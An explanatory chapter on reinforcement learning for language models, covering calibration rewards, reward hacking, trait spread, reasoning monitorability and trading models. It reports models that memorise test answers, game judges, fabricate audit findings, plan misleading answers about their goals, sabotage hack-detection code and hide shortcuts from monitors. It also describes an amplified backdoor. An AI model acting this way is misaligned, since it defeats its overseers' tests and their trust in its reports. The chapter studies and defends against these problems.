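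Liang and colleagues trained Abstain-R1, a 3-billion-parameter model, to decline unanswerable questions and also explain what is missing. It earns 0.3 for declining such a question and another 0.7 if a second model judges the explanation correct. For example, if a question asks for x² + y but never defines y, the model should point out that y is undefined. On an answerable question, it earns 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for declining.

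The last penalty keeps the model from declining too readily. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of solving a problem if it is answerable, and can explain what is missing if it is unanswerable. Without the penalty, declining has the higher expected reward once the model estimates more than a one-in-three chance that the problem is unanswerable. With the penalty, that estimate has to exceed 60%.

| | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Unanswerable: correctly explained |
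|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Abstain-R1 without the penalty | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

Liang and colleagues emphasize that accuracy rose from 48.8% to 57.2%. But the same kind of training without unanswerable questions reached 67.5%, so teaching the model to decline lowered accuracy by about 10 points. Even with the penalty, the model refused one in five answerable questions.

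The reward for explaining also contributed less than the headline figures suggest. A model trained without it still correctly explained 50.2% of the unanswerable questions, largely because it had imitated good explanations before reinforcement learning began. Putting five examples in the untrained model's prompt raised its rate to 44.4%.

### Setting the required confidence in the prompt

The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use. Someone brainstorming may want every guess, while a pharmacist may want an answer only if it is almost certainly right. With a fixed penalty, each level of caution needs a separately trained model. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the required confidence in the question, which would avoid the need for separate models, but only if a model can learn to adjust its answers to the stated level.

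An earlier attempt put a confidence target t, such as 0.9, in each prompt and penalized each error by t/(1 − t), but it failed because the model behaved the same at every target. Its developers blamed the difficulty of learning many thresholds at once, and other researchers suggested that a single model lacked the capacity to do so. In *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, He, He and colleagues (2026) found a simpler cause, which is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards.

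After the division, abstentions get an advantage of +1 in a group with four abstentions and four wrong answers, and −1 in a group with four abstentions and four right answers, whatever the target. Without the division, these advantages are +0.5 and −0.5 for a target of 50%, and +4.5 and −0.5 for a target of 90%. The 90% target therefore makes abstention more likely unless right answers are at least nine times as common as wrong ones, as the target requires. The division removed the target's effect from every group with only two kinds of outcome, and groups with all three were rare.

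Without the division, a few high-target questions could dominate an update, because the penalty for a wrong answer is 9 at a target of 90% and 99 at 99%. He and colleagues multiplied all the rewards for a question by (1 − t)^b, where t is the target, which leaves the threshold unchanged. With b = 1 and a target of 90%, for example, a right answer scores 0.1 and a wrong one scores −0.9. The signal was too weak to learn from when b stayed at 1, and the abstention rate swung sharply when b stayed at 0, so they raised b gradually from 0 to 1 during training.

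As the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way declined more questions, from about 19% to about 49% averaged over eight tests. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested at the highest target. This shows that one model can learn to adjust its caution. When it had to answer every question, it was nearly as accurate as a model with ordinary training (57.4% versus 58.2%).

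The model fell short of its accuracy target mainly on obscure facts. On school mathematics, its accuracy never fell below the target. On SimpleQA, a test of little-known facts, it averaged 38 points below the target, while a model that was wrong every time it answered would have averaged 45 points below. A larger model, with 30 billion parameters, averaged 37 points below. In mathematics, a model can check its work and notice when two attempts disagree, but when it doesn't know a fact, it may have nothing to check, and a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

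### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of deciding whether to answer, a model can always answer and state how confident it is. Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and its reward is

R = y − (q − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have used since 1950. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

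p − [ p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² ] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only if q equals p, so the best policy is to state the true probability. At a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns an average reward of 0.36, while stating 100% earns 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. The average reward for stating the true probability is p², which grows with p, so the best policy also chooses the answer most likely to be right.

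The first term of the reward, y, is essential because with the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues point out that some earlier methods had this weakness. The choice of scoring rule also matters. If a logarithmic score, another standard rule for forecasts, replaced the squared penalty, an answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, would earn 0.6 − 0.673 = −0.073 on average. That is less than the 0 the model would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

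RLCR is closely related to penalties for wrong answers. Suppose a user accepts an answer only if its stated confidence exceeds a target t, and gains 1 − t if the answer is right and loses t if it is wrong. He and colleagues prove that the RLCR reward is twice this gain or loss, averaged over all targets from 0 to 1. The reward therefore prepares a model for every such penalty for error at once and leaves the choice of target to the user.

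Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The unfamiliar tasks covered general knowledge, science, common sense and mathematics. A calibration error of 0.37 means that stated confidence and accuracy differed by 37 percentage points on average.

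| | Familiar: accuracy | Familiar: calibration error | Unfamiliar: accuracy | Unfamiliar: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model estimating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Even ordinary training reduced the calibration error on the familiar task, because the model started out overconfident and its accuracy rose somewhat closer to its confidence. On unfamiliar tasks, accuracy hardly changed and confidence rose, so the error grew. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on the familiar task but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar tasks, it halved the base model's error to 21 points, which is still large. If the model reports 80% confidence on an unfamiliar subject, a user can't safely assume that its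 answer has an 80% chance of being correct.

The improvement comes mainly from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty before stating its confidence reduced the error on the familiar task only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without this analysis, the RLCR model still had an error of just 0.09 and used less than half as many tokens.

In one version of Puri and colleagues' method, the model gives several answers with a probability for each, and training applies the same squared penalty to every answer. If only one answer can be right, the probabilities may not add up to more than 1. A list of diagnoses with probabilities gives a doctor more to work with than a single diagnosis or a refusal, but the first diagnosis on the list was right 43% of the time, compared with 55% for a model trained with RLCR to give only one.

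### Errors that people miss

All of these rewards need a reference answer, and nearly all the tests use short answers that a program or a judge model can mark. A longer text such as a biography may contain dozens of claims, some of them matters of judgment. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their framework counts such a text as wrong if it contains one false claim, and that it does not account for milder ways of showing uncertainty, such as leaving out a doubtful detail. These experiments do not show that a model trained to decline short questions would also leave doubtful claims out of a long text. The reader is then the only check on the long text, so it matters how easy the remaining errors are to notice.

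Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied this with models that take images as well as text. Five volunteers judged whether each statement matched a picture, with a limit of 20 seconds. Some errors were obvious, such as describing a clear sky when the picture was full of clouds. Others were elusive, such as calling a boat wooden when its material was hard to make out.

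Researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. Its accuracy on their test rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. Ten people then looked at false statements from picture descriptions by the trained and untrained models, without knowing which model had written them. They recognized 70% of the untrained model's errors as false, but only 60% of the trained model's.

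If the same rates applied to the test questions, undetected errors would still have fallen from about 12% to 9% of all answers, because the trained model made far fewer errors. But each remaining error was more likely to mislead. The study used only 100 false statements per model, so the 10-point difference is only suggestive. The participants also saw only false statements, so a suspicious person would have scored well without looking closely.

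Pang and colleagues then increased the penalty for errors on questions that the volunteers had found hard to judge. They also dropped GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would have canceled these weights as it did the confidence targets. Accuracy on elusive errors rose from 56.8% to 65.1%, and people recognized 77.2% of the remaining false statements. This reward requires knowing both the right answer and how often people get it wrong, so it can't be computed for a claim that nobody has checked.

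## What happens when a model earns the reward but misses its purpose?

A model can earn a high reward without doing its task as intended. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require a plan to cheat, because training makes any rewarded behavior more frequent, however it first arose.

A model can earn the reward but miss its purpose because the checker is incomplete, as when a set of tests covers too few cases. A learned judge can also give higher scores to answers that are no better. Or a check can work perfectly but measure the wrong quantity, as when Pyatkin and colleagues' model filled its answer with the required keywords and never solved the problem about flowers. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) compares a badly specified reward to King Midas's wish that everything he touched turn to gold, which lost him his food and his daughter.

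### A program that passes its tests

Suppose a model has to write a program that identifies leap years. It earns a reward of 1 if the program passes four tests, answering "no" for 2023 and 2025 and "yes" for 2024 and 2028. A program that stores 2024 and 2028 and answers "no" for all other years passes without containing any rule about leap years. A program that mistakenly treats every year divisible by 4 as a leap year also passes, although 1900 and 2100 are not leap years. Both programs earn the same reward as a correct one.

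Suppose that on a harder task, honest attempts pass the tests 20% of the time, while programs with stored answers always pass and make up 2% of attempts. The average reward is 0.98 × 0.2 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.216, so a program with stored answers has an advantage of 0.784, while honest attempts average slightly below zero. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of writing a program with stored answers, the expected gradient is the share of such programs times their average advantage, or 0.02 × 0.784 = 0.0157.

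With steps of size 1, the shortcut takes about 55 updates to grow from 2% to 10% of attempts, but only about 33 more to reach 90%. Growth is slow at first because few samples contain the shortcut, so a developer who inspects only the early part of a run could easily miss it. Honest attempts would normally improve during training too, but the shortcut keeps an advantage as long as some honest attempts fail.

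*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the same product of share and average advantage to predict how behaviors spread under GRPO. The report found that a behavior's frequency before reinforcement learning helped with prediction, but that adding its advantage under the reward improved the predictions. It compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 training runs.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a behavior that is very rare at the start. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Zhang (2026) planted a behavior in two models. It appeared at most 0.2% of the time but earned more reward than the models' own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised its frequency to between 40% and 98% on inputs like those in training, and to between 13% and 30% on other inputs.

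Held-out tests, which the model never sees, can remove the shortcut's advantage. Ten such tests on random years would expose the leap-year program with stored answers about 94% of the time. But the program that only checks divisibility by 4 is wrong for only three years in every 400, so the same tests would miss its mistake 93% of the time. Test writers therefore need to include cases such as 1900 deliberately, or select tests that known faulty programs fail, as DeepSeek did for R1.

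Harder tasks need stricter tests. If the tests pass 6% of programs that return stored answers, training discourages this shortcut on tasks where honest attempts pass 20% of the time. But on tasks where honest attempts pass only 2% of the time, the shortcut earns a higher average reward under the same tests.

### How often leading models do it

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's o3 hacked the reward in 0.7% of 1,087 attempts at one set of software tasks and in about 30% of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks (*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, 2025). METR suggested that the rate was higher on the research tasks because the model could see the whole scoring program in those tasks.

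Counts of hacks depend on someone recognizing each one. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this problem in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests so that they contradicted the written instructions. A program could then pass only by departing from the instructions, so the pass rate was the rate of hacking. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version of the benchmark. That figure doesn't apply to ordinary work, where a solution that follows the instructions can also pass.

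Hiding the tests brought the hacking rate close to zero. On another version of the tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Some of the hacking evidently happened because the model had no acceptable way to report that a task was impossible, much as a right-or-wrong reward gives no credit for answering "I don't know".

The problem persists in newer models. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites developers' own reports of reward hacking in recent leading models and notes that the hacks have become more varied and sophisticated as models have improved.

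### Judges with exploitable tastes

A learned judge can reward the appearance of quality. *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) had a 2-billion-parameter model grade its own answers from 0 to 9 and used the grades as rewards for GRPO. The 60 runs produced very different models, including one whose answers were simply claims that its draft was complete and deserved full marks. This was a toy project, and the model had often given itself a 9 even before training.

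Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar weakness when they trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as an auditor to investigate other models for hidden bad behavior. They first based the reward on how concerning the auditor's findings were, then tried an all-or-nothing reward on models with a planted behavior. Under these rewards, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions it had not established.

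The researchers then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model in the same scenario, a method that was harder to exploit. They also used models with nothing planted in them for half of the training, so an auditor that always reported a problem would lose reward. The resulting auditor scored 72.7 for investigation quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It also scored 99.6 on a measure of avoiding false alarms.

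Using several judges can help if their weaknesses differ. If an empty but impressive answer has a 20% chance of fooling each of three judges, and their errors are independent, it fools all three only 0.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they all make the same errors. In Taşaltı and colleagues' experiment, two larger judges were no better than the original at detecting an altered number, which suggests that shared weaknesses are common. A rubric leaves a judge less discretion, but the judge still decides whether the answer meets each criterion.

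### A rising score for the wrong quantity

Even an accurate reward can give a false impression of progress if it combines several quantities. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training an agent for office work with a reward for completed tasks minus penalties. The combined score rose 21.3 points, from 58.9% to 80.2%, but the task score alone rose 11 points, from 69.3% to 80.3%. About half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties rather than solving more tasks.

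The developers wanted fewer penalties too, so this was not a hack. But a chart of the combined reward would have looked the same if the penalties had concerned something trivial. Developers can tell the two cases apart by reporting each part of the reward separately and testing the finished model on a measure that training never used.

### From shortcuts to wider misbehavior

Reward hacking on coding tasks can affect a model's behavior in other settings. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave a model documents describing reward hacks. They then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to such hacks.

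Once the model learned to hack these tasks, it also behaved worse on quite different tests, in ways its training had not rewarded. It cooperated with malicious requests. When asked a simple question about its goals, it planned a misleading answer in its reasoning about half the time. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the code 12% of the time.

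Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in longer tasks with tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the reward hacking. Telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable also reduced its other misbehavior by 75% to 90%, even though it still hacked more than 99% of the time.

MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that a model learns from its training texts to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that permission to cheat weakens this association. Permission doesn't make the hacked programs correct, so developers would still need better tests. The extra documents and the choice of vulnerable tasks made hacking much more likely than in normal training, so these rates do not describe released models.

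A related concern is reward-seeking, in which a model comes to favor what its grader rewards over the task its developers intended. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI designed a test for it. They take versions of a model from different points in its reinforcement learning and train each on invented documents that describe what its grader prefers and what another authority, such as users or the law, prefers. They then measure whose preferences each version follows. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find that this training made the model a reward seeker.

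Training on more kinds of task might make reward-seeking more likely to emerge, as it does in the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*. This is presumably because working out what a grader rewards can earn reward on every task, while a particular shortcut works on only a few. The toy model doesn't show how large this effect would be in a real system.

### Finding the pressure behind a trait

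Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down changes in a trait's frequency during reinforcement learning into the training pressures that drive them, and quantifies those pressures. The researchers verified it on several training pipelines and models. Developers can use it to identify which pressure makes a misaligned trait more common and change that pressure, instead of arguing about which explanation sounds most plausible.

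In separate work, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show how a trait can spread even when the reward takes no account of it. For a trait that can be judged from the text alone, the change in its average level after one update is

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

In this equation, s measures the trait in an answer, and ω is the answer's probability after the update divided by its probability before. The covariance is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability. It is one term of the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The second term covers changes in the trait score of the same answer, which can matter for traits measured inside the network.

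A reward that checks only correctness can still train a model to agree with users more often. In an invented example, users' prompts contain a suggested answer, and the model agrees with it 40% of the time. It is right 80% of the time when it agrees and 30% of the time when it doesn't, so half of all its answers are right. An update multiplies the probability of every right answer by 1.1 and of every wrong one by 0.9. This raises the share of answers that agree from 40% to 0.32 × 1.1 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 42.4%.

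If agreeing answers were right 20% of the time and disagreeing answers 70%, the same update would lower agreement to 37.6%. If both groups were right equally often, agreement would stay at 40%. A developer could therefore keep the update from shifting agreement by changing how often the suggestions in the training data are right.

Soubki and colleagues first confirmed the pattern in a small artificial policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. With the same reward throughout, a trait rose when they tied it to good answers and fell when they tied it to bad ones. They then trained a language model with half a billion parameters on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with suggested answers, which were right between 10% and 90% of the time. To measure agreeableness, they compared how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt suggested it and when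 the prompt suggested a different wrong one. The changes calculated from the covariance closely matched those they measured directly.

The formula requires the answer's probability after the update, so it explains a change that has already happened. The method in *Beam Model Technical Report* is closer to a forecast because it uses measurements taken before reinforcement learning.

### Written reasoning as evidence

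Readers who can't check a model's answer may look at its written reasoning, and developers read the same text for signs of reward hacking. The reasoning is useful evidence only if people can understand it and it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a reward for the final answer doesn't guarantee either.

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied the first condition. Language drift means that a model's wording moves away from ordinary human language. In one of their examples, a small model trained on school mathematics problems confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. They define drift as the average KL divergence between human language and the model's output, which consists of reasoning z and an answer y to a prompt x. The expected reward depends only on

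π(y | x) = Σ π(y | x, z) π(z | x)

where the sum runs over all possible reasoning texts. Any change in the reasoning that leaves the chance of a right answer intact leaves the reward intact too. Sullivan and Koller prove that this kind of training therefore places no upper limit on drift. Supervised training does, because the model has to match a fixed set of texts.

That proof shows what training permits, but not what it usually causes. In the accompanying experiments, reinforcement learning produced more drift than supervised training when the task was new to the model and training could not just draw out a skill the base model already had. Separate runs from the same model and data also produced models that used language differently, so one model might not be able to interpret another's reasoning.

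Sullivan and Koller also prove that a cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach. This result is less alarming because their measure of drift covers answers as well as reasoning, so a model can drift just by making fewer mistakes than people do. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time. If a model is right 99% of the time, its answers alone give a divergence of about 0.14. If it is wrong once in a million tries, they give about 1.06. Both figures hold even if the model reasons in clear English, and the divergence keeps growing as errors become rarer.

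They reply that if a model correctly answered a problem people can't solve, and its reasoning still read like typical human reasoning, the words would have changed their meaning. That argument applies only to such problems, and the proof doesn't show how much reward a model would lose under a practical limit on drift. DeepSeek's reward for keeping to one language lowered programming scores only slightly.

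Developers can at least measure how readable a model's reasoning is. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that they publish an average score from 0 to 4 for how easily a person could follow the reasoning without outside help. A model calibrated against human ratings would assign the scores. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already report evidence on readability, but they define and measure it differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

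A model's written reasoning can be readable and still omit shortcuts the model took. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that when Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to a model's written reasoning, the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies a poorly specified reward as a separate cause of reasoning that is hard to monitor.

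Penalizing shortcuts that a monitor flags can backfire by teaching a model to leave them out of its reasoning. Suppose honest attempts earn an average reward of 0.2, while a shortcut earns 1 if the monitor misses it and −1 if the monitor flags it. If the monitor flags 80% of the shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning and 10% of those it doesn't, a mentioned shortcut earns −0.6 on average and an unmentioned one earns 0.8. Training then favors the unmentioned shortcut over honest work.

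Developers can avoid this by keeping the monitor's verdict out of the reward. They can read the flagged attempts and fix the test or judge that let the shortcut succeed. Just discarding the flagged attempts would be less effective, because the shortcuts the monitor missed would remain in the training data and still earn reward.

Hu and colleagues use the monitor differently in their method, GRAFT. When the monitor flags a hack, GRAFT confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacking, including hacks the monitor could not detect, and the model still learned the intended task. They have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

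## What happens when language models trained this way are put to trade?

Language models can read news and company reports, which most earlier trading policies could not use. Researchers have therefore used the methods that teach these models mathematics to train them to trade, replacing the answer checker with a program that looks up what the market did. Several did better than competing methods in backtests, but most of the tests are too short to show that the training taught them to predict prices.

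### Turning prices into a reward for text

The model receives documents about a company, writes an analysis and ends with a decision such as "buy". A program compares the decision with the price movement and returns a number, which is the only feedback GRPO needs. But this number is a less reliable signal than the score for a mathematics answer, because a good trade often loses money.

Suppose a share has a 52% chance of rising after a certain kind of news. The model writes eight analyses, four ending in "buy" and four in "sell", and each gets a reward of 1 if the direction is right and −1 if it is wrong. If the share rises, each "buy" gets an advantage of +1 and each "sell" gets −1, and the signs reverse if it falls. The average advantage of "buy" is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04, and it takes about 2,500 independent cases for that average to be two standard errors above zero. Writing more analyses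 of the same news doesn't help, because they are all scored against the same market outcome.

As in mathematics, the reward also ignores the reasoning, so a false claim that leads to a profitable decision becomes more likely.

### Trading-R1

In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to write an investment report ending in one of five decisions, from "strong sell" to "strong buy". Their data cover 12 large American companies and two index funds from January 2024 to May 2025. Each input combines news, price indicators, company accounts, the views of analysts and insiders, and economic statistics. They made about 20 versions of each input by leaving out or reordering parts, so the 100,000 examples describe fewer than 5,000 combinations of asset and day, many of which share the same market movements.

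To label the right decision, they smoothed the price, calculated its percentage change over 3, 7 and 15 days, and divided each change by its recent standard deviation. They then combined the three results:

signal = 0.3 S₃ + 0.5 S₇ + 0.2 S₁₅

For each asset, the highest 15% of signals count as "strong buy", the next 32% as "buy", then 38% as "hold", 12% as "sell" and the lowest 3% as "strong sell". Dividing by the standard deviation makes a 3% rise count for more in a steady share than in a volatile one.

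The text describes the labels as future price changes, but the printed algorithm compares each price with an earlier one. If the training code matches the printed algorithm, the labels describe a trend already present in the model's inputs, and the reward trains the model to recognize that trend instead of predicting future changes.

Training has three stages, which teach structure, then evidence, then decisions. Each stage begins with imitation, continues with GRPO, and ends with further training on the model's own best reports. For the imitation examples, the researchers collected recommendations from OpenAI's reasoning models. Those models don't output their full reasoning, so other models filled in plausible steps leading to each recommendation.

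Each stage has its own reward:

- **Structure:** 60% of the score depends on the number of sections, with full marks for five to seven, and 40% on formatting such as headings and bullet points.
- **Evidence:** a bullet point earns up to 0.4 for an opinion of suitable length, 0.35 for containing a quotation and 0.25 for naming a source. The score also depends on the number of bullet points.
- **Decision:** an exact match with the label earns 1, and the right direction with the wrong strength earns 0.75. Other decisions cost between 0.75 and 2.25.

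The evidence formula checks only whether a quotation is present, not whether it is genuine or true. In a sample report on Microsoft, for example, the model writes a passage formatted as a quotation that puts the 50-day average price at $388.54 and the 200-day average at $411.72. The passage then wrongly states that the 50-day average is higher and treats this as a sign of strength.

The decision reward favors buying. Given how often each label occurs, a model that ignored its inputs would average a reward of about −0.06 by always answering "buy", −0.33 with "hold" and −0.92 with "sell". Xiao and colleagues wanted to penalize false buy signals most heavily, but the largest penalty in their printed table is for answering "strong sell" when the label is "strong buy".

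They separated the stages because an earlier version, Trading-R0, had failed with a single combined reward. It alternated between satisfying the format and guessing at the market, and often wrote short, repetitive text that passed the structural checks but contained no useful analysis.

The test ran from June to August 2024 on five companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. The table gives the average of the six returns.

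| Model | Average return over three months |
|---|---|
| Trading-R1 | 5.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% |
| Supervised training only | 1.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 1.5% |
| Qwen-4B without this training | −1.1% |

Trading-R1's full training method did better than either kind of training alone, but the test lasted only three months, which provides very little evidence. Its Sharpe ratios ranged from 0.86 to 2.72, and the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio from a test this short is about 2. The comparison also leaves out the simplest alternative, holding the shares throughout.

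Xiao and colleagues excluded the test months from training but kept the months that followed, so the model had trained on later news and accounts of the same companies. This material could reveal how the companies had fared. The researchers recommend the model for research support and advise against relying on it for high-stakes decisions.

### Checking the reasons as well as the return

*Trade-R1* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that rewarding a model only for returns leads to reward hacking. The model can memorize which shares did well during the training period, choose them again and invent reasons for the choice.

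The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on Chinese market news from July 2024 to June 2025. Each input contained about 30,000 tokens and an instruction to follow one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. The model chose a portfolio, and the market reward r was the portfolio's return over the next ten days minus that of a share index, after trading costs.

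To check the reasoning, a search program first finds the passages about the chosen shares. A judge model then scores three things from 0 to 1: whether the passages support the reasoning, whether the decision follows from the reasoning, and whether the passages support the decision. The average of these scores is s. One version of the reward is r + 2s, which adds the same bonus for good reasoning whatever the return. The other depends on the return:

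- r (0.5 + s) if r is above 0
- r (2 − s) if r is 0 or less

With this version, a gain of 4 percentage points earns 6 if the reasoning is perfect and 2 if it is worthless. A loss of 4 points earns −4 if the reasoning is perfect and −8 if it is worthless. Simply multiplying r by s would give a loss with worthless reasoning a reward of 0, so the model could avoid the penalty by reasoning badly. When Sun and colleagues tried this, the reasoning score averaged 0.71 on profitable decisions and 0.58 on losing ones.

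The new formula still rewards luck, since a worthless argument for a winning share gets a reward of 2 and a perfect argument for a losing one gets −4. Sun and colleagues show that the formula reduces the noise from badly argued gains. But it also multiplies well-argued gains by 1.5, which increases the noise as much as the signal. If every answer in a group makes a gain and has the same reasoning score, GRPO cancels the multiplier when it divides by the standard deviation.

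The test covered July to October 2025. Sun and colleagues also tried the models on American shares, which played no part in training.

| | Chinese shares: return | Chinese shares: hallucination rate | American shares: return | American shares: hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share index | 17.9% | | 10.4% | |
| Before training | 32.6% | 1.9% | 16.9% | 6.9% |
| Market reward only | 37.6% | 22.5% | 12.6% | 14.1% |
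| Fixed bonus for reasoning | 39.4% | 0.4% | 11.4% | 9.2% |
| Bonus that depends on the return | 37.8% | 0.1% | 15.3% | 8.0% |

The jump in hallucinations from 1.9% to 22.5% is good evidence that a market reward alone can damage a model's reasoning. Checking the reasoning prevented this on Chinese shares. The evidence that training increases profit is weaker. The untrained model already beat the Chinese index by 15 points, and training added only 5 to 7. On American shares, every trained version earned less than the untrained model, although the gap for the last version was small compared with the variation between runs.

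The judge's score on Chinese shares also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97, but the model had been trained to raise it. Sun and colleagues warn that longer training might lead the model to exploit the judge.

### A simpler decision

In *FinSMART*, Iacovides, Zhou and Mandic (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model only to label news articles as positive, negative or neutral. The correct label is positive if the share rose that day and beat the S&P 500 by more than 0.5 percentage points, and negative if it fell and trailed the index by more than 0.5 points. The model receives a reward of 2 for a correct positive or negative label and 0.1 for a correct neutral one. It receives −1.5 for confusing positive with negative and −1 for any other mistake. The small reward for correct neutral labels discourages the model from labelling everything neutral.

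The researchers used same-day returns for training because next-day returns were too noisy. For articles from one source, the untrained model's labels had a correlation of 0.41 with returns on the day of publication and 0.03 with returns on the next day. FinSMART therefore learned to recognize news that had already moved the price, but the test measured its profit on the following day.

After training on articles up to the end of 2018, the model traded from January 2019 to June 2021. Each day it bought the 35% of companies with the most positive news and shorted the 35% with the most negative. Its daily returns added up to 265%, compared with 110% for FinDPO, an earlier model trained on human labels. The Sharpe ratios were 1.97 and 1.12. Retraining every six months raised the total return to 406%. (The abstract puts the improvement over FinDPO at 220%, but the reported returns imply 141%.)

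These figures leave out trading costs, which would be high for a portfolio rebuilt every day. FinSMART earned about 42 basis points a day. Opening and closing all the long and short positions takes four trades, which at 10 basis points each would cost 40 of those 42. The base model is also much newer than the test period, so its training data may have included accounts of the 2020 crash and recovery it was tested on.

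*Alpha-R1* (2025) trains a model to choose among existing trading signals rather than among shares. In one comparison, the model's annual return was 79 percentage points higher than Qwen3-8B's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 28 to 129 points.

### Targets that are easier to learn

Questions about future events also have uncertain outcomes, but the reward can suit them better if the model answers with a probability. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) used questions from Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens. A 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines and gave a probability q that the event would happen. The reward was −(q − y)², where y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. Damani and colleagues used the same squared penalty to teach calibration.

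GRPO's division by the standard deviation also caused trouble here. Suppose an event has a 90% chance of happening, and half the answers in a group say 90% while the other half say 100%. The overconfident answers score 0.01 higher if the event happens and 0.19 lower if it doesn't. On average they score 0.01 lower, so training should favor 90%. After the division, however, the better half always gets an advantage of +1 and the worse half −1, whatever the size of the difference. The overconfident answers score higher nine times out of ten, so training favors them.

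With ordinary GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, often exactly 0 or 1. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards cut that share to 7.9%, but some answers mixed languages or turned into gibberish. Turtel and colleagues added penalties for such text and got their most accurate forecasts with ReMax, which subtracts a baseline without dividing. They trained the model on 10,000 Polymarket questions and 100,000 automatically generated ones, using each once and in date order. They then tested it on 1,265 later questions.

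| | Average squared error | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| After training, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Always answering 50% would score 0.25. The trained model was more accurate than the much larger o1 but well behind the market price. In a simulation of buying or shorting one contract per question, it still made $52, while o1 made $39. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that the price doesn't reflect. If the outcomes were independent, the standard error of each profit would be about $14, so the trained model's lead over o1 could easily be luck. The simulation also assumed that a contract was available within one cent of the last quoted price.

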